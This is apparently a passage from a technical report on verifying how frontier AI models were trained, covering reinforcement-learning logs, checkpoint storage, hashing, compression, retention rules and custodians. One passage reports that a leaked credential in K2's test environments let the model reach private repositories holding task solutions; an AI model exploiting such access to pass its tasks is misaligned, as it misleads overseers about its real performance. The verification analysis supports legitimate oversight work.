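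Cryptographic proof may become an alternative to re-execution for small fine-tunes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that proves, without revealing the data, that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model and a committed dataset. It handles LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning. Proving each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, and anyone can check the final proof in under 200 milliseconds. If each step covers one sequence of 2,048 tokens, proving a fine-tune of 1 billion tokens would take 95 to 176 days on a single prover. The developers measured these speeds themselves, and their method replaces some of the model's calculations with approximations that are easier to prove.

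### Why reinforcement learning is harder

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The K2 team had the model try each task between 8 and 128 times, depending on the subject, and compared the attempts with one another:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

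If two of four attempts score 1 and the other two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failed attempts get −1. The update then makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failed attempts less probable.

The developer cannot commit in advance to the text a model will generate during reinforcement learning, because that text depends on weights that do not exist yet. The attempts used in the 500th update, for example, come from weights shaped by hundreds of earlier updates, and therefore depend on all the earlier attempts. This is why the dataset-derived seed of Choi and colleagues cannot cover reinforcement learning.

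A developer can still commit to much of the process beforehand. It can then commit to each batch of attempts after the model produces it and before using it in an update.

| Part of the record | When to commit | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, prompts and software environments | before the stage | whether they contain forbidden material |
| Scoring code and any model used as a judge | before the stage | whether the logged attempts get the same scores again |
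| Sampled text, with each token's probability and the model version that produced it | before the update | whether the committed weights give the text similar probabilities |
| Search results, tool outputs and simulated users' replies | before the update | what the model read |
| Discarded attempts, with reasons | before the update | whether the developer followed its own selection rules |
| Weights and optimizer state | after the update, at the stage's interval | whether a re-run on the logged attempts gives the same result |

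Once the attempts are in the log, re-running an update resembles any other re-execution, but the verifier cannot calculate the update from the text alone. It also needs the probability the model gave each token when writing it. The K2 team weighted each token by its current probability divided by this original probability, with a maximum weight of 2. A token whose probability had risen from 0.2 to 0.3 would have a weight of 1.5.

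The model version matters because the K2 team kept training while the model worked on long tasks. An attempt could switch to new weights partway through, so different versions could write different parts of the same text. The team dropped any attempt containing a token from a version more than five updates old. To check the probabilities, the verifier needs the weights of each version involved. It can reconstruct versions between two committed checkpoints by re-running the logged updates, though this adds some rounding noise.

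The probability check can show that the committed model could plausibly have written the text, but not that the log includes every attempt. A verifier also cannot always repeat the scoring exactly when the judge is a language model. In some K2 tasks, the model searched live web pages that may have changed by the time of an audit, so the developer has to store what the model saw.

The environments need checking too, because they can contain more than the developer intended. The K2 team found that a GitHub credential in its test environments had at first given the model access to private repositories, including solutions to its tasks. The team trained the model only on text it generated, not the text its tools returned. But the generated text can draw on anything the model has read, so a search for dangerous documents has to include the tool outputs.

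### How much to log

The text itself takes up relatively little space. The largest K2 batches held 2,048 attempts of up to 128,000 tokens each, or about 268 million tokens in total. Storing each token in four bytes and its probability in another four would take up to 2.1 gigabytes per update. A stage of 1,000 such updates would produce at most 2.1 terabytes for the attempts it used, about three times the size of the model's published weights. Discarded attempts, page images and the software environments would add to this.

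Developers would have to change their practices to keep these logs. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes that developers normally discard the sampled text after the updates that use it. The K2 team archived messages and tool calls for inspection, but not the exact tokens and probabilities, which went only to the training software.

Some recent work has begun to record parts of this process. *FSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under a limited budget, includes a checklist of code versions, configuration hashes, logs of actions and outcomes, and records from the scoring program. Such records link the reported results to a particular run, but confirming the training would still require re-running it. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead tries to infer from the released model, without any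 training logs, whether its developer used a given prompt in training. According to the paper, prompts the model already handled well often leave only weak traces. An auditor must also already have the prompt, so this approach could support a training record but not replace one.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. If the teacher writes the text in advance, the developer can commit to the resulting dataset and the verifier can re-run the training as usual. The *SLAI T-Rex* fine-tune worked this way, training the model on a dataset of self-distilled examples. In some methods, the student writes the text and the teacher assesses it during training. The K2 team used one of these methods for its smallest model, and that method needs the same kind of log as reinforcement learning.

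Re-execution can confirm that a student model trained on a teacher model's text, but not what the teacher trained on. A developer could truthfully declare every document used to train the student even if the teacher had trained on material the student was not supposed to learn from. This problem now extends beyond fine-tuning to pretraining, for which the K2 team's data pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The record should therefore identify each teacher by the hash of its weights and, if the same developer trained it, include the teacher's training record. When the teacher belongs to another company, the verifier may only be able to search the text the teacher generated.

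## The cost of storing and moving checkpoints

In pretraining, checkpoints account for nearly all the disk space a training record takes up. At four bytes per token, the illustrative run's 20 trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes, which is less than the size of six of its checkpoints.

### The size of one checkpoint

A training program usually keeps four numbers for every parameter. It does most of its calculations with a 16-bit version of the weight, which takes 2 bytes. It also keeps a 32-bit copy (4 bytes), because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Adam's two running averages take 4 bytes each:

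2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

A checkpoint of the illustrative run, with 1 trillion parameters, therefore takes up 14 terabytes.

Published checkpoint sizes are close to what the 14-byte rule gives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, reports 7.7 terabytes for a full pretraining checkpoint of a model with 501.3 billion parameters, compared with 7.0 under the rule. The software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) saves only 12 bytes per parameter because it leaves out the 16-bit weights and rebuilds them from the 32-bit copy after loading. The table also includes Solar Open, using the average save size that Lablup measured.

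| Model and stage | Parameters | Checkpoint | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 102 billion | 1.3 TB | 12.7 |
| Olmo-core test model | 166.7 billion | 2.0 TB | 12.0 |
| Beam, pretraining | 501.3 billion | 7.7 TB | 15.4 |
| Beam, reinforcement learning | 501.3 billion | 14.5 TB | 28.9 |

Beam's checkpoints nearly doubled in size when reinforcement learning began, although the number of parameters stayed the same. A regulator estimating storage needs should ask for measured sizes at each stage of training.

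Training with 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic does not necessarily shrink the checkpoint. The system in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) saves low-precision weights in 16 bits, and Olmo-core rebuilds its 8-bit copies after loading. The choice of optimizer affects checkpoint size more. A checkpoint would take 10 bytes per parameter with an optimizer that keeps a single 32-bit running average, and 6 with one that keeps none.

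### Moving the files

At 14 terabytes per checkpoint, the three schedules produce 1.4, 14 and 140 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The table assumes a network connection that carries 100 gigabits per second without interruption.

| Checkpoints | Total size | Time to move everything | Speed needed to keep up with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 PB | 1.3 days | 1.3 Gbit/s |
| 1,000 | 14 PB | 13 days | 13 Gbit/s |
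| 10,000 | 140 PB | 130 days | 130 Gbit/s |

A checkpoint takes about 19 minutes to move to another site. The densest schedule produces one every 14.4 minutes, so a developer sending every checkpoint would fall steadily behind.

An audit requires far less data. For each segment it samples, the verifier needs the starting checkpoint and the 32-bit weights at the segment's end, which total 18 terabytes and take 24 minutes to move. This assumes that weights and optimizer state are hashed separately, as suggested earlier. Transfers for a 1 per cent audit would take 24 minutes with 100 checkpoints, 4 hours with 1,000 and 40 hours with 10,000. With 10,000, the transfers would take longer than the re-execution, which takes 24 hours on a cluster as fast as the original. Transfers would add little time for a verifier with a slower cluster, because it could fetch the next segment's data while re-running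 the current segment.

Short segments also make start-up time more important. After failures in Beam's pretraining, the training program took a median of 4.2 minutes to initialize and another 34 minutes to reach 90 per cent of its normal speed. A verifier with similar software would spend seven hours initializing 100 separate re-runs, and every 14.4-minute segment would end before the cluster reached that speed. The 24-hour estimate for a 1 per cent audit is therefore too low for the densest schedule, unless the verifier can load each new checkpoint into a program already running.

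### Storage as a share of training cost

The storage overhead for a run is

share of training cost = (checkpoints × size × monthly price × months) ÷ cost of training

Prices vary with the provider, region and contract size, so the examples here use assumed round figures. Active storage, which returns a file at once, costs $20 per terabyte per month. Archival storage, which may take hours to return a file, costs $1 per terabyte per month. An hour on one GPU costs $2.50. If the illustrative run used 16,384 GPUs, as Llama 3 did, it would take about 39 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $100 million.

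| Checkpoints | Active storage for a year | Archival storage for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $336,000 (0.3%) | $17,000 (0.02%) |
| 1,000 | $3.4 million (3.4%) | $168,000 (0.2%) |
| 10,000 | $34 million (34%) | $1.7 million (1.7%) |

The percentages are shares of the assumed training cost. They cover one copy of each file and exclude retrieval and network charges. A verifier who draws segments months after a run can usually wait a few hours for a file, so there is little reason for a rule to require active storage at twenty times the price.

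The overhead is higher for models that use only a small part of their weights for each token. The cost of training depends mainly on the parameters in use, but a checkpoint has to hold all of them. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. Reflection pretrained it in 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $8 million at the assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Keeping 1,000 of its checkpoints in active storage for a year would cost $1.8 million, or 23 per cent of the pretraining cost. Archival storage would cost $92,000, or 1.1 per cent. Beam's GPUs were GB300s, a recent type that may well cost more than the assumed price. At twice that price, both percentages would halve.

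### Pauses and hashing

Saving a checkpoint can also pause training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that each save initially stopped training for about 60 seconds. Saving in the background cut this to 6–8 seconds, and further changes brought it below one second. Under the densest schedule, 10,000 pauses of 60 seconds would add up to 6.9 days, or 6.9 per cent of the illustrative run. Pauses of 7 seconds would add up to 19 hours, and pauses of under one second to less than 3 hours, or about 0.1 per cent of the run. The schedule with 1,000 checkpoints would lose a tenth as much time.

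Other measurements also support saving in the background. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes models that simulate physical scenes, it shortened training by 4 per cent for a smaller model and 9 per cent for a larger one, compared with stopping to save every 30 minutes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) completed whole saves in under 10 seconds for models of up to 40 billion parameters. It spreads copies over several kinds of storage to suit different kinds of failure, but a later verifier can use only the copies that remain after the run ends.

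*DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains that saving in the background can be slower than stopping training to save if the system allocates new memory for each checkpoint, copies the weights there and then writes them out. If the optimizer changes the weights during the copy, the file could also mix weights from two steps, and re-execution could not reproduce it. Beam's software prevents this by making the optimizer wait until the copy is complete. Reflection describes the effect on training speed as negligible, and saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps during reinforcement learning.

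Hashing has to run in parallel to keep up. At an assumed speed of 1 gigabyte per second, a single processor would need nearly four hours to hash 14 terabytes. If 16,384 GPUs split the work, each hashes about 0.85 gigabytes in less than a second. *Sentry* (2025) describes how GPUs can build a Merkle tree over a model's weights using SHA-256 or similar functions. AFTUNE, the fine-tuning audit system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, splits the numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and then hashes the list of results.

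In AFTUNE's tests, hashing usually caused most of the slowdown because it occupied the GPUs and halted training. But AFTUNE hashes some data at every optimizer step, whereas even the most frequent schedule for the illustrative run requires hashing only every 40 steps. A developer could also hash the copy that background saving has already placed in ordinary memory, so the GPUs could keep training.

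Liu and Sharma found that straightforward commitments to the state at every step would make the record too long, and too slow to produce and check. They instead use a fingerprint of the weights, which a verifier can compare with a later checkpoint by distance, and a separate hash of the optimizer state, which needs to match exactly only from one step to the next.

### Saving only the weights

The easiest way to shrink a checkpoint is to leave out the 16-bit weights, as Olmo-core does. This cuts the illustrative checkpoint from 14 to 12 terabytes, and the verifier can still recompute those weights from the 32-bit copy as long as the record states how to round it.

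Leaving out the optimizer state saves much more. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on one of the Qwen models, reports 923 gigabytes for a full checkpoint and about 225 gigabytes for the 16-bit weights alone. For the illustrative run, the 16-bit weights would take 2 terabytes and the 32-bit weights 4 terabytes.

A verifier cannot re-run training accurately from such a file, but it can still test whether the model has learned the declared documents and measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints. Suppose the developer keeps 1,000 full checkpoints and, between them, another 9,000 copies of the 32-bit weights:

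1,000 × 14 TB + 9,000 × 4 TB = 50 PB

This is about a third of the 140 petabytes needed for 10,000 full checkpoints. The verifier could look for unusual movement in the weights at 14.4-minute intervals, but would have to start every re-run from one of the 1,000 full checkpoints. Storing the extra copies as 16-bit weights would reduce the total to 32 petabytes, though rounding might hide some of the small movements over 40 steps.

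*FlashNext-RL* also avoids storing the same data twice. Some parts of its model never change during training, so the software writes them once and links every exported copy of the weights to those files. When a fine-tune leaves most of a model unchanged, this could eliminate most of the storage needed without affecting verification.

### Storing differences between checkpoints

Consecutive checkpoints contain similar numbers, so a developer can store one in full and then only the changes. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) does this without losing information. It ranks all the values a weight can take by size and records how many places the weight has moved, because comparing digits directly can exaggerate a change. For example, 0.999 and 1.000 are close in value but differ in every digit. ULPack also uses the size of the old weight to predict how many digits the change will need, which shortens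 the record further.

The method reduced weights from four public training runs to between 33 and 79 per cent of their original size. It worked best on 16-bit checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart near the end of training, and worst on 32-bit checkpoints, whose last digits are close to random and barely compress. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) also reports reducing 16-bit differences to 38 per cent late in training.

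These results suggest smaller savings for full checkpoints, which consist mostly of 32-bit numbers. Srinivasan Ashok did not test optimizer state, which accounts for two thirds of the illustrative run's 12-terabyte checkpoint. If the optimizer state did not shrink at all and the 32-bit weights shrank to 79 per cent of their original size, the checkpoint would still take up 11.2 terabytes. Compression is more useful for the extra weight-only copies, especially 16-bit ones.

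Frequent checkpoints compress slightly better because the weights change less between them. For one run, halving the spacing from 10,000 to 5,000 steps reduced the average stored size from 57 to 53 per cent, so twice as many checkpoints took 1.85 times as much space.

Compression speed should not be an obstacle. Waddington and Constantinescu (2025), in *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, compressed checkpoints at about 3 gigabytes per second on 16 processor cores, so six 16-core machines could keep up with the densest schedule. ULPack compresses more tightly but is roughly ten times slower than one of the faster methods it was compared with.

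Because decompression restores every bit, the restored checkpoints still match their committed hashes. But each file depends on the one before it. To recover checkpoint 500, the verifier needs the last full copy and every difference since then, and one damaged file makes every later one unreadable until the next full copy. Developers would need to store full copies regularly and could not delete a file in the middle of a chain without first rewriting the next one.

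### Lossy compression

Lossy methods discard some information to save more space. *BitSnap* (2025) rounds each number in the optimizer state to one of 256 values chosen for its group, which halves the stored size. It also stores changes to the weights in a sixteenth of the space. If both figures held for the illustrative run, a 14-terabyte checkpoint would shrink to about 4.4 terabytes.

If a checkpoint is compressed by rounding its numbers, the restored copy no longer matches a hash of the original. The developer could hash the rounded version instead, but a re-run would then start from a slightly different state than the original run did and finish at slightly different weights. This error is most harmful over short segments, where the weights move least, so lossy compression undermines the main advantage of frequent checkpoints. Rounding would also rule out bitwise comparison, unless the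 developer continued its own training from the rounded state after each save.

### Recomputing missing checkpoints

AFTUNE's sparse checkpoints save disk space at the cost of extra computation. For blocks that each cover a few layers of the model over a few steps, *Trusting What You Cannot See* gives the total storage as

storage = (⌈T/B_S⌉ ÷ I_C) × (|θ| + |s|) + (⌈L/B_L⌉ + 1) × T × (|x| + |∇x|)

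- T is the number of training steps, and B_S is the number of steps in a block.
- I_C is the checkpoint interval: a value of 8 means the developer stores a checkpoint at every eighth block boundary.
- |θ| and |s| are the sizes of the weights and the optimizer state.
- L is the number of layers, and B_L is the number of layers in a block.
- |x| and |∇x| are the sizes of the values and gradients that pass between groups of layers in one step.
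- The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

The first part of the formula covers checkpoints, and only this part shrinks as I_C grows. The second covers the data passed between layers.

That second part would be far too large for pretraining. Suppose the model in the illustrative run passes 16,384 two-byte numbers per token between layers and has ten groups of layers. Storing the values and gradients at all 11 boundaries would add 36 terabytes per step and about 14,400 petabytes over the whole run, roughly 100 times as much as the densest checkpoint schedule.

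Storing only sparse checkpoints is more practical. The developer could hash the state at all 10,000 boundaries but store only every tenth checkpoint, reducing storage from 140 to 14 petabytes. To check a segment, someone would first have to recompute an average of 180 steps from the last stored checkpoint, which takes 65 minutes on a cluster as fast as the original. For 100 segments, this recomputation uses 4.5 per cent of the run's training compute, on top of the 1 per cent for the audit itself. If the verifier does the recomputation with the declared data, each matching intermediate hash also confirms another segment.

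All of this depends on bitwise reproducible training. AFTUNE stores a checkpoint at every boundary for any layers that cannot meet this condition.

The measured costs come from fine-tuning. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter model with an optimizer that keeps no running averages.

| Block size | Extra training time | Storage for 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB |
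| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB |

Switching to AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer, increased the extra training time for an 8-billion-parameter model from 21 to 33 per cent and storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes. The slowdown was generally smaller for larger models, but pretraining on thousands of GPUs is too different for these percentages to apply.

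### How much overhead is acceptable

Shavit identifies three sources of ongoing overhead in verification: the time lost to saving, the storage of training records until inspection, and the computing power for re-execution. He expects all three to grow roughly in line with the developer's total training compute. He considers a 1 per cent overhead acceptable and 20 per cent much less so, but this is a political judgement and isn't based on a measured threshold. He adds that very strict verification may have made countries less likely to comply with arms control in the past.

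Storage and re-execution must be considered together because more checkpoints can reduce the hours the verifier must re-run. The table uses the earlier example of a verifier who wants a 95 per cent chance of drawing part of a one-day alteration. It combines the costs of re-execution, a year's storage and one-second pauses, all as shares of the cost of training.

| Checkpoints | Re-execution | Total with archival storage | Total with active storage |
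|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 26% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 4.7% | 37% |

The densest schedule is by far the cheapest way to reach this level of assurance with archival storage, but it costs more than the middle schedule with active storage. Hashing 10,000 states and storing every tenth would cost about 16 per cent with archival storage or 20 per cent with active storage, mostly for recomputation. This option therefore makes sense mainly when a developer has no access to archival storage.

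None of these options meets a 1 per cent limit. Within that limit, a developer could store 1,000 checkpoints in an archive for 0.2 per cent and spend the remaining 0.8 per cent on re-running eight selected segments. The chance that those segments include part of a one-day alteration would be about 8 per cent. Deleting unselected checkpoints early, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, would reduce storage further.

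### Failed and experimental runs

The final model accounts for only part of a developer's training. In Shavit's design, the developer must keep records for every run on the chips that inspectors sample, because inspectors cannot tell from a piece of a model's weights whether it came from a large run or a small one. Abandoned branches need checkpoints too. For K2-Horizon, the calculated upper limit on repeated work was an additional 36 per cent. If the illustrative run grew by that much, the checkpoints stored under the middle schedule would increase from 14 to 19 petabytes.

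If the rule sets a fixed number of checkpoints per run, the checkpoints from small experiments could cost far more than those from the main run. A model a tenth the size of the illustrative one, trained on a tenth as many tokens, needs about a hundredth of the computing power, but each of its checkpoints is a tenth of the size. One hundred such experiments would use about as much computing power as the main run. With 1,000 checkpoints each, they would produce 140 petabytes, ten times as much as the main run under the same schedule.

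Setting the interval by the amount of computation avoids this. Under the middle schedule, the developer saves a checkpoint each time a run has used as much computation as the full cluster performs in 2.4 hours. Each experiment uses 24 hours' worth, so it would need only ten checkpoints. All 100 experiments would add 1.4 petabytes, or a tenth of the main run's storage.

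## How long checkpoints are kept and who holds them

The cost examples so far assumed the developer stores its checkpoints for a year. A verifier may need them for longer, and some parts of a training record become unusable before anyone deletes them.

### What a developer can keep

| Material | Size for the illustrative run | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of checkpoints and documents | about 0.6 TB | confirming that a surviving file is the original |
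| Code, settings, seeds, software versions | small | interpreting and re-running everything else |
| Training data | 80 TB | searching for forbidden documents |
| 100 sparse checkpoints | 1,400 TB | re-running any day of training |
| 10,000 dense checkpoints | 140,000 TB | re-running any 14.4-minute segment |
| Compatible hardware | at least 175 GPUs | reproducing the original rounding |

The hardware figure assumes GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Just holding a 14-terabyte checkpoint takes 175 of them, and the calculations require additional memory.

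Nobody can re-execute a segment from its checkpoint alone. A checkpoint is a long list of numbers, and the next one depends on everything that acted on them:

next weights = update(weights, optimizer state, data, code, settings, random numbers, rounding)

The verifier needs the data to calculate a gradient, and the code to know which numbers in the checkpoint belong to which layer and how the optimizer uses them. The protocol of Su and colleagues therefore includes the loss function, optimizer, batch size, stopping rule and preprocessing in the description of a training task. Preprocessing is easy to overlook, but if the developer keeps its documents and loses the program that split them into tokens, a newer version may split the same text differently and change every later batch.

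A segment therefore stays re-executable only as long as its shortest-lived part:

re-executable period = shortest period for which the checkpoints, data, software and compatible hardware all survive

Five years of checkpoints with one year of data give one year of re-execution.

Hardware may be the most expensive part to preserve. Reserving 200 GPUs at the assumed price of $2.50 an hour would cost $4.4 million a year, more than twice the cost of archiving all 10,000 checkpoints. Shavit expects that keeping compatible clusters available could be quite challenging. Training that gives identical results on different chips would remove the need for compatible clusters, but it would be slower, as described earlier.

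### Keeping everything until inspection

Under the simplest retention rule, from Shavit's design, the developer stores the whole training record until the verifier has inspected it. His worked examples aim to catch a large run within 30 days of its end, so the storage period after training could be short.

This rule gives the verifier the most freedom. The verifier can draw segments after the developer has committed to the whole run, check every segment for unusual weight movement, and examine the segments next to any that fails. Storing 1,000 checkpoints in an archive for six months would cost $84,000 at the assumed price, less than 0.1 per cent of the training cost.

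Keeping checkpoints "until inspection" makes the retention period depend on how quickly the verifier works. A backlog could leave the developer storing files for years, while a prompt inspection could allow their deletion a month after training. The rule should set a latest date for inspection and a minimum retention period that applies even after a passed inspection.

The retention requirement should also cover what happens when files go missing. Suppose an honest developer loses 1 per cent of its checkpoints at random. Checking a segment requires two checkpoints, so about 2 per cent of segments cannot be checked, and an audit of ten segments has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of these. Keeping a second copy at another site, with the same but independent risk of loss, would cut that chance to about 0.2 per cent.

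Shavit compares verification with a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. A verifier may be unable to tell refusal from accidental loss, so developers should have to report a loss when they discover it. A loss reported before the draw is much less suspicious than one discovered after it.

### Committing, drawing and deleting

SciCheck, a scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, avoids most of the storage because the trainer keeps only the segments drawn from each epoch. The draw uses randomness generated after the trainer commits to that epoch's checkpoints, such as the hash of the next block in a shared ledger.

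This reduced peak storage 5- to 17-fold for models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The saving was smallest when a run had few segments. For example, storage for the 300,000-parameter convolutional network fell from 292 to 60 megabytes. Its run had only 83 segments, so the ten drawn for checking made up an eighth of the record.

The saving could be larger for the illustrative run. With 1,000 checkpoints, daily commitments and ten segments drawn in total, the developer would hold at most one day's checkpoints and the drawn segments. This would cut storage 42-fold, from 14,000 terabytes to about 330.

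But the scheme has a flaw, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. If the total number of draws is fixed and the trainer learns the result after each epoch, the trainer will know after the last draw that the rest of the run will go unchecked. In the illustrative run, the last of ten random draws would fall, on average, around day 91. The remaining nine days cover 1.8 trillion tokens, and the end of a run often contains the short, influential stages described earlier.

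To fix this, they propose deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, always with the same probability. The draws on day 41 then cannot be predicted from those on day 40, and every segment remains at risk of being checked until the end of the run. With a probability of 1 per cent, the illustrative run would still average ten draws, but the verifier would have to budget for a varying number, between 4 and 16 in about 96 per cent of runs. Nguyen and colleagues drew all ten segments at the start of each experimental run and did not implement the ledger, so the fix is still untested.

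Alternatively, an outside custodian could receive each day's checkpoints and delete the ones the verifier did not want, so the developer would never learn which segments had been drawn. With 1,000 checkpoints, this would need a connection of 13 gigabits per second throughout the run.

Neither repair makes deletion reversible. After the files are deleted, the verifier can still compare hashes to confirm that the segments form one continuous run, but it can no longer measure how far the weights moved, so it has to do that first. If a drawn segment later fails, the verifier can't examine the neighbouring segments because their files are gone. Delaying deletion by perhaps a week would leave time to screen the files and add less than a petabyte of storage under the middle schedule.

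*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's AI activities, suggests a similar approach for sensitive data. The developer sends hashes of the data, the verifier picks a random sample without seeing the content, and the developer stores only that sample. The report warns that announcing selections while the work is ongoing could make the sample less reliable.

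### Regenerating checkpoints on request

A developer could instead keep sparse checkpoints and recreate the ones between them when the verifier asks. Choi and colleagues suggest this for verifiers with a smaller cluster, with the developer re-running a sampled segment and saving checkpoints at ever closer intervals. They propose it as future work and have not tested it.

*Verde* (2025) describes a version of this for disputes between two parties who trained the same model and got different results. A referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints and finds the first segment at the end of which the two parties' hashes differ. Both parties re-run that segment with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process repeats until only one optimizer step is in dispute.

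Searching a 4,000-step segment takes four rounds if the remaining steps are divided into ten parts each time. Each party re-runs 4,000, 400, 40 and finally 4 steps. The total of 4,444 is only 11 per cent more than re-running the segment once. Each party also stores about ten new checkpoints per round (140 terabytes in the illustrative run), while saving every step would take 56 petabytes.

*Verde* compares results from two parties, but a verifier normally deals with only one developer. The verifier would therefore have to re-run the first segment itself or find someone else to do it.

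Regeneration therefore works only if the developer still has the data, the software and suitable machines, and is willing to use them when it is already under suspicion. The new run must also pass through the same states as the original. The verifier can confirm this exactly if training is bitwise reproducible and the developer committed to hashes at the dense boundaries during the original run.

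If the rerun does not reproduce the original run exactly, the regenerated checkpoints show only what happened in the rerun. They are tied to the original only because the rerun starts from the same sparse checkpoint and ends within the tolerance of the next. With a 1 per cent tolerance and daily checkpoints, 2 billion undeclared tokens could still go unnoticed. Without exact reproduction, regeneration therefore reduces the verifier's work but does not make the check more sensitive.

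Early experiments are a poor guide to how far apart stored checkpoints can be. Jia and colleagues trained small image models for many epochs and found that saving a checkpoint about once an epoch kept the reproduction error well below the error from re-running all of training in one piece. Frontier pretraining goes through most of its data about once, so the same rule could leave only one checkpoint, at the end of training.

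Regeneration can also cost more than storage. One day on the illustrative cluster costs about $1 million, while archiving all 10,000 checkpoints for a year costs $1.7 million. If the verifier expects to request two or more days of regeneration a year, keeping the files is cheaper for the developer.

| Retention rule | Peak storage with 1,000 segments | What the verifier can re-run later |
|---|---|---|
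| Keep everything until inspection | 14 PB | any segment, until the deletion date |
| Commit, draw and delete | about 0.33 PB | the ten drawn segments |
| Keep 100 and regenerate the rest | 1.4 PB | any day, if data, software and hardware survive |

### A question nobody planned for

Suppose that, two years after the illustrative run, scientists discover that a laboratory technique once considered harmless makes a toxin much easier to produce. A government adds papers on the technique to its list of hazardous data, then asks whether the model was trained on any of them.

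If the developer kept its declared data, the verifier can search it without checkpoints. Archiving 80 terabytes for two years would cost about $1,900 at the assumed price, so the developer would save little by deleting the data early.

An audit done at the time of training also keeps its value, because re-execution works the same way whatever the documents are about. If the developer passed two years ago, that result still supports the declaration, subject to the original tolerance and audited fraction.

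If only the hashes survive, the search becomes much weaker. The verifier can hash its own copy of a paper and look for a match, but it would miss the paper if the two copies differed by a single character. Liu and Sharma add a rolling hash, which a program can update as it moves along a text, so that later verifiers can check any fragment of the training data against the record.

Finding papers that the developer never declared is harder, and none of the three retention rules solves the problem. If the developer deleted everything after a successful inspection, the verifier has nothing to re-run. Drawing and deleting leaves only ten random segments, and the verifier cannot exchange them for more relevant ones. With regeneration, the verifier can choose any day, but a few hundred papers are too small an addition to detect with a 1 per cent tolerance.

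Sparse checkpoints still allow the memorization test described earlier to be run on the newly listed papers. With 100 checkpoints, a sudden jump in memorization would suggest the day the developer trained on them. Choi and colleagues measured this effect on large samples of declared documents, so it is unknown how well the test would work for a few hundred papers.

The verifier could also ask each checkpoint questions about the technique and see when the model began answering correctly. That might narrow the search to a few days of declared data. Both tests need only the weights and the software to run the model, so the verifier could run them on newer hardware. Keeping 100 copies of the 16-bit weights would take 200 terabytes and cost $2,400 a year in archival storage.

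The developer could therefore keep different parts of the record for different periods. It could keep hashes, code and settings indefinitely. It could keep the data and the daily copies of the weights for as long as anyone uses the model or a later model built from it, and for some years afterwards. It could delete the full checkpoints, which are much larger, after inspection and a fixed waiting period.

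Long retention may also deter violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving programs securely until methods for analysing them improve. A developer that knows today's tests are weak still has to consider what a verifier might detect later.

### Who should hold the files

The choice of custodian affects the risk that checkpoints will be stolen, lost or withheld more than the risk that they will be altered. If the verifier already has the hashes, it will notice any change to a file, whoever made it. But a hash cannot restore the original, so an altered file is as useless as a lost one unless someone has another copy.

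| Custodian | Theft | Loss | Refusal | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | no new organisation gains access | mistakes or bankruptcy | highest, since an audit may harm it | developer |
| Cloud provider | more staff and systems to protect | low, but an account may close | may side with a large customer | developer |
| Private escrow agent | one agent may hold several companies' models | agent may fail | low if the contract names the verifier | developer |
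| Government body | a target for foreign spies, and may misuse the files itself | budget cuts or reorganisation | low at home, high towards a rival state | taxpayers or a levy on developers |
| International body | a target for many states | depends on members' funding | host country may block access | member states |
| Several holders of parts of a key | a thief needs the file and enough parts | too many lost parts make the file unreadable | one holder cannot block access if the threshold allows for it | whoever stores the file |

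These ratings are judgements, since no such archive is known to exist for frontier training.

The main argument against sending checkpoints to another organisation is that they could be stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting weights from the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. It notes that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards and redistribute it. A checkpoint saved before safety training may have no safeguards at all. Scher and Thiergart include protection against weight theft among the measures that need early work.

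The agenda favours custody enforced by hardware and suggests that this could support international verification, though it does not present hardware as a complete solution. One advantage of archived weights is that they can stay encrypted and offline for months, whereas deployed weights have to be available on many connected machines. But verification requires keeping many more versions of the model, and for longer, than a company might otherwise choose.

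Leaving the files with the data-centre operator avoids moving them. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of training records, which they thought could be ready in less than a year. The operator holds the records, which stay encrypted except when in use at a data centre that both sides trust. The operator may be the developer or a cloud company that depends on the developer's business, so the verifier still needs its own copy of the hashes.

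Software escrow is a model for private custody. A supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. A similar contract could preserve a training record if the developer goes bankrupt. But the checkpoints take up 1.4 petabytes, far more than ordinary source code. An escrow customer also receives the code to use it, whereas a verifier should normally have access to the checkpoints only on a neutral cluster. The developer may contest the release when the verifier needs the files, so the contract has to define the conditions for release in advance.

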